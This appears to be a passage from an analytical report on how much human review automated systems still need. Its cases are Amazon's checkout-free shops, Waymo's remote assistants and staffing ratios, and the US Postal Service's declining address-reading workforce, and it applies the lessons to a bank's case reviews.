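Few companies publish how often people help their automated systems, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the need is falling. In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, which have no checkout, cameras and sensors record what customers take, and software charges them when they leave. Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion* quotes a Gizmodo article that said more than 1,000 people in India watched and labelled videos to make sure the bills were right. Citing The Information, Gizmodo reported that 70% of sales needed human review in 2022, a figure Amazon calls inaccurate.

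Amazon (2024) also denies that the shops rely on people watching remotely, saying that employees label real and artificial shopping data to improve the software and don't watch live video to produce receipts. This does not rule out people checking some sales from recordings afterwards, and Amazon does not publish its own review rate. The 70% figure is anonymous and covers a single year, so even if it is right, it can't show how the rate has changed.

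Cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, can ask a remote assistant for advice, for example on how to get around an obstacle, but the car does the driving and can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an assistant's shift per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

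Those figures count staff rather than requests. In reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but gave no rate for any year. It also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A count of requests would therefore greatly overstate how often people influence the driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often staff intervene.

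Requests per mile can fall while the total work rises. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut their work per car by 85%. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, doubts that the industry can do without remote assistants soon.

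Rare events also set a minimum for staffing. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and the company eventually paused the service.

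Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars. It has since begun changing them, and is giving cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. A bank may also still refer cases under rules it wrote when it was small, and it should review those rules before a busy day produces more referrals than its staff can handle.

### A lasting fall at the US Postal Service

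The US Postal Service has reduced human review far more than the German tax offices, where most returns still reach an official. When its sorting machines can't read an address, they send an image to an employee, who types in what is missing. The first centre for this work opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and within three years there were 55. According to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99%. Since 2014 only the Salt Lake City centre has remained.

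The table combines that account with The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) and a peak staff figure from NALC, the letter carriers' union:

| | Images a year | Staff | Images per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 19 billion | about 32,000 | about 600,000 |
| 2015 | 2 billion | 1,600 | 1.25 million |
| 2024 | about 840 million | 730 | 1.15 million |

(The 2024 total assumes 2.3 million images on every day of the year.)

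The number of images and the number of staff both fell by more than 95%, so here the work did not fall more slowly than the cases. One reason may be that even a badly written address takes only seconds to process, about 3.5 on average according to one undated USPS account. The Postal Service also organised the work better. At first, employees had to move to terminals assigned to particular cities, but later a shared queue let any employee process an image from anywhere in the country.

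The workload fell partly because software improved and partly because people send far fewer handwritten letters. The share of addresses that machines could not read fell about fiftyfold, but the number of images sent to people fell only about 23-fold. Some work came back when the remaining centre took over harder tasks, such as change-of-address mail, from those that closed. The centre also handles parcels, and machines could read only about 80% of those in 2016.

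Reading addresses on mail suits automation unusually well. Addresses follow a stable format, hardly anyone writes one badly to deceive the machine, and the number of handwritten letters is falling. A bank's address repairs are similar, so their number might fall in the same way, but its fraud reviews are not. Even with the advantages of mail, the Salt Lake City centre was still hiring in early 2016, well past the ten-year life reported in the Tribune in 1994.
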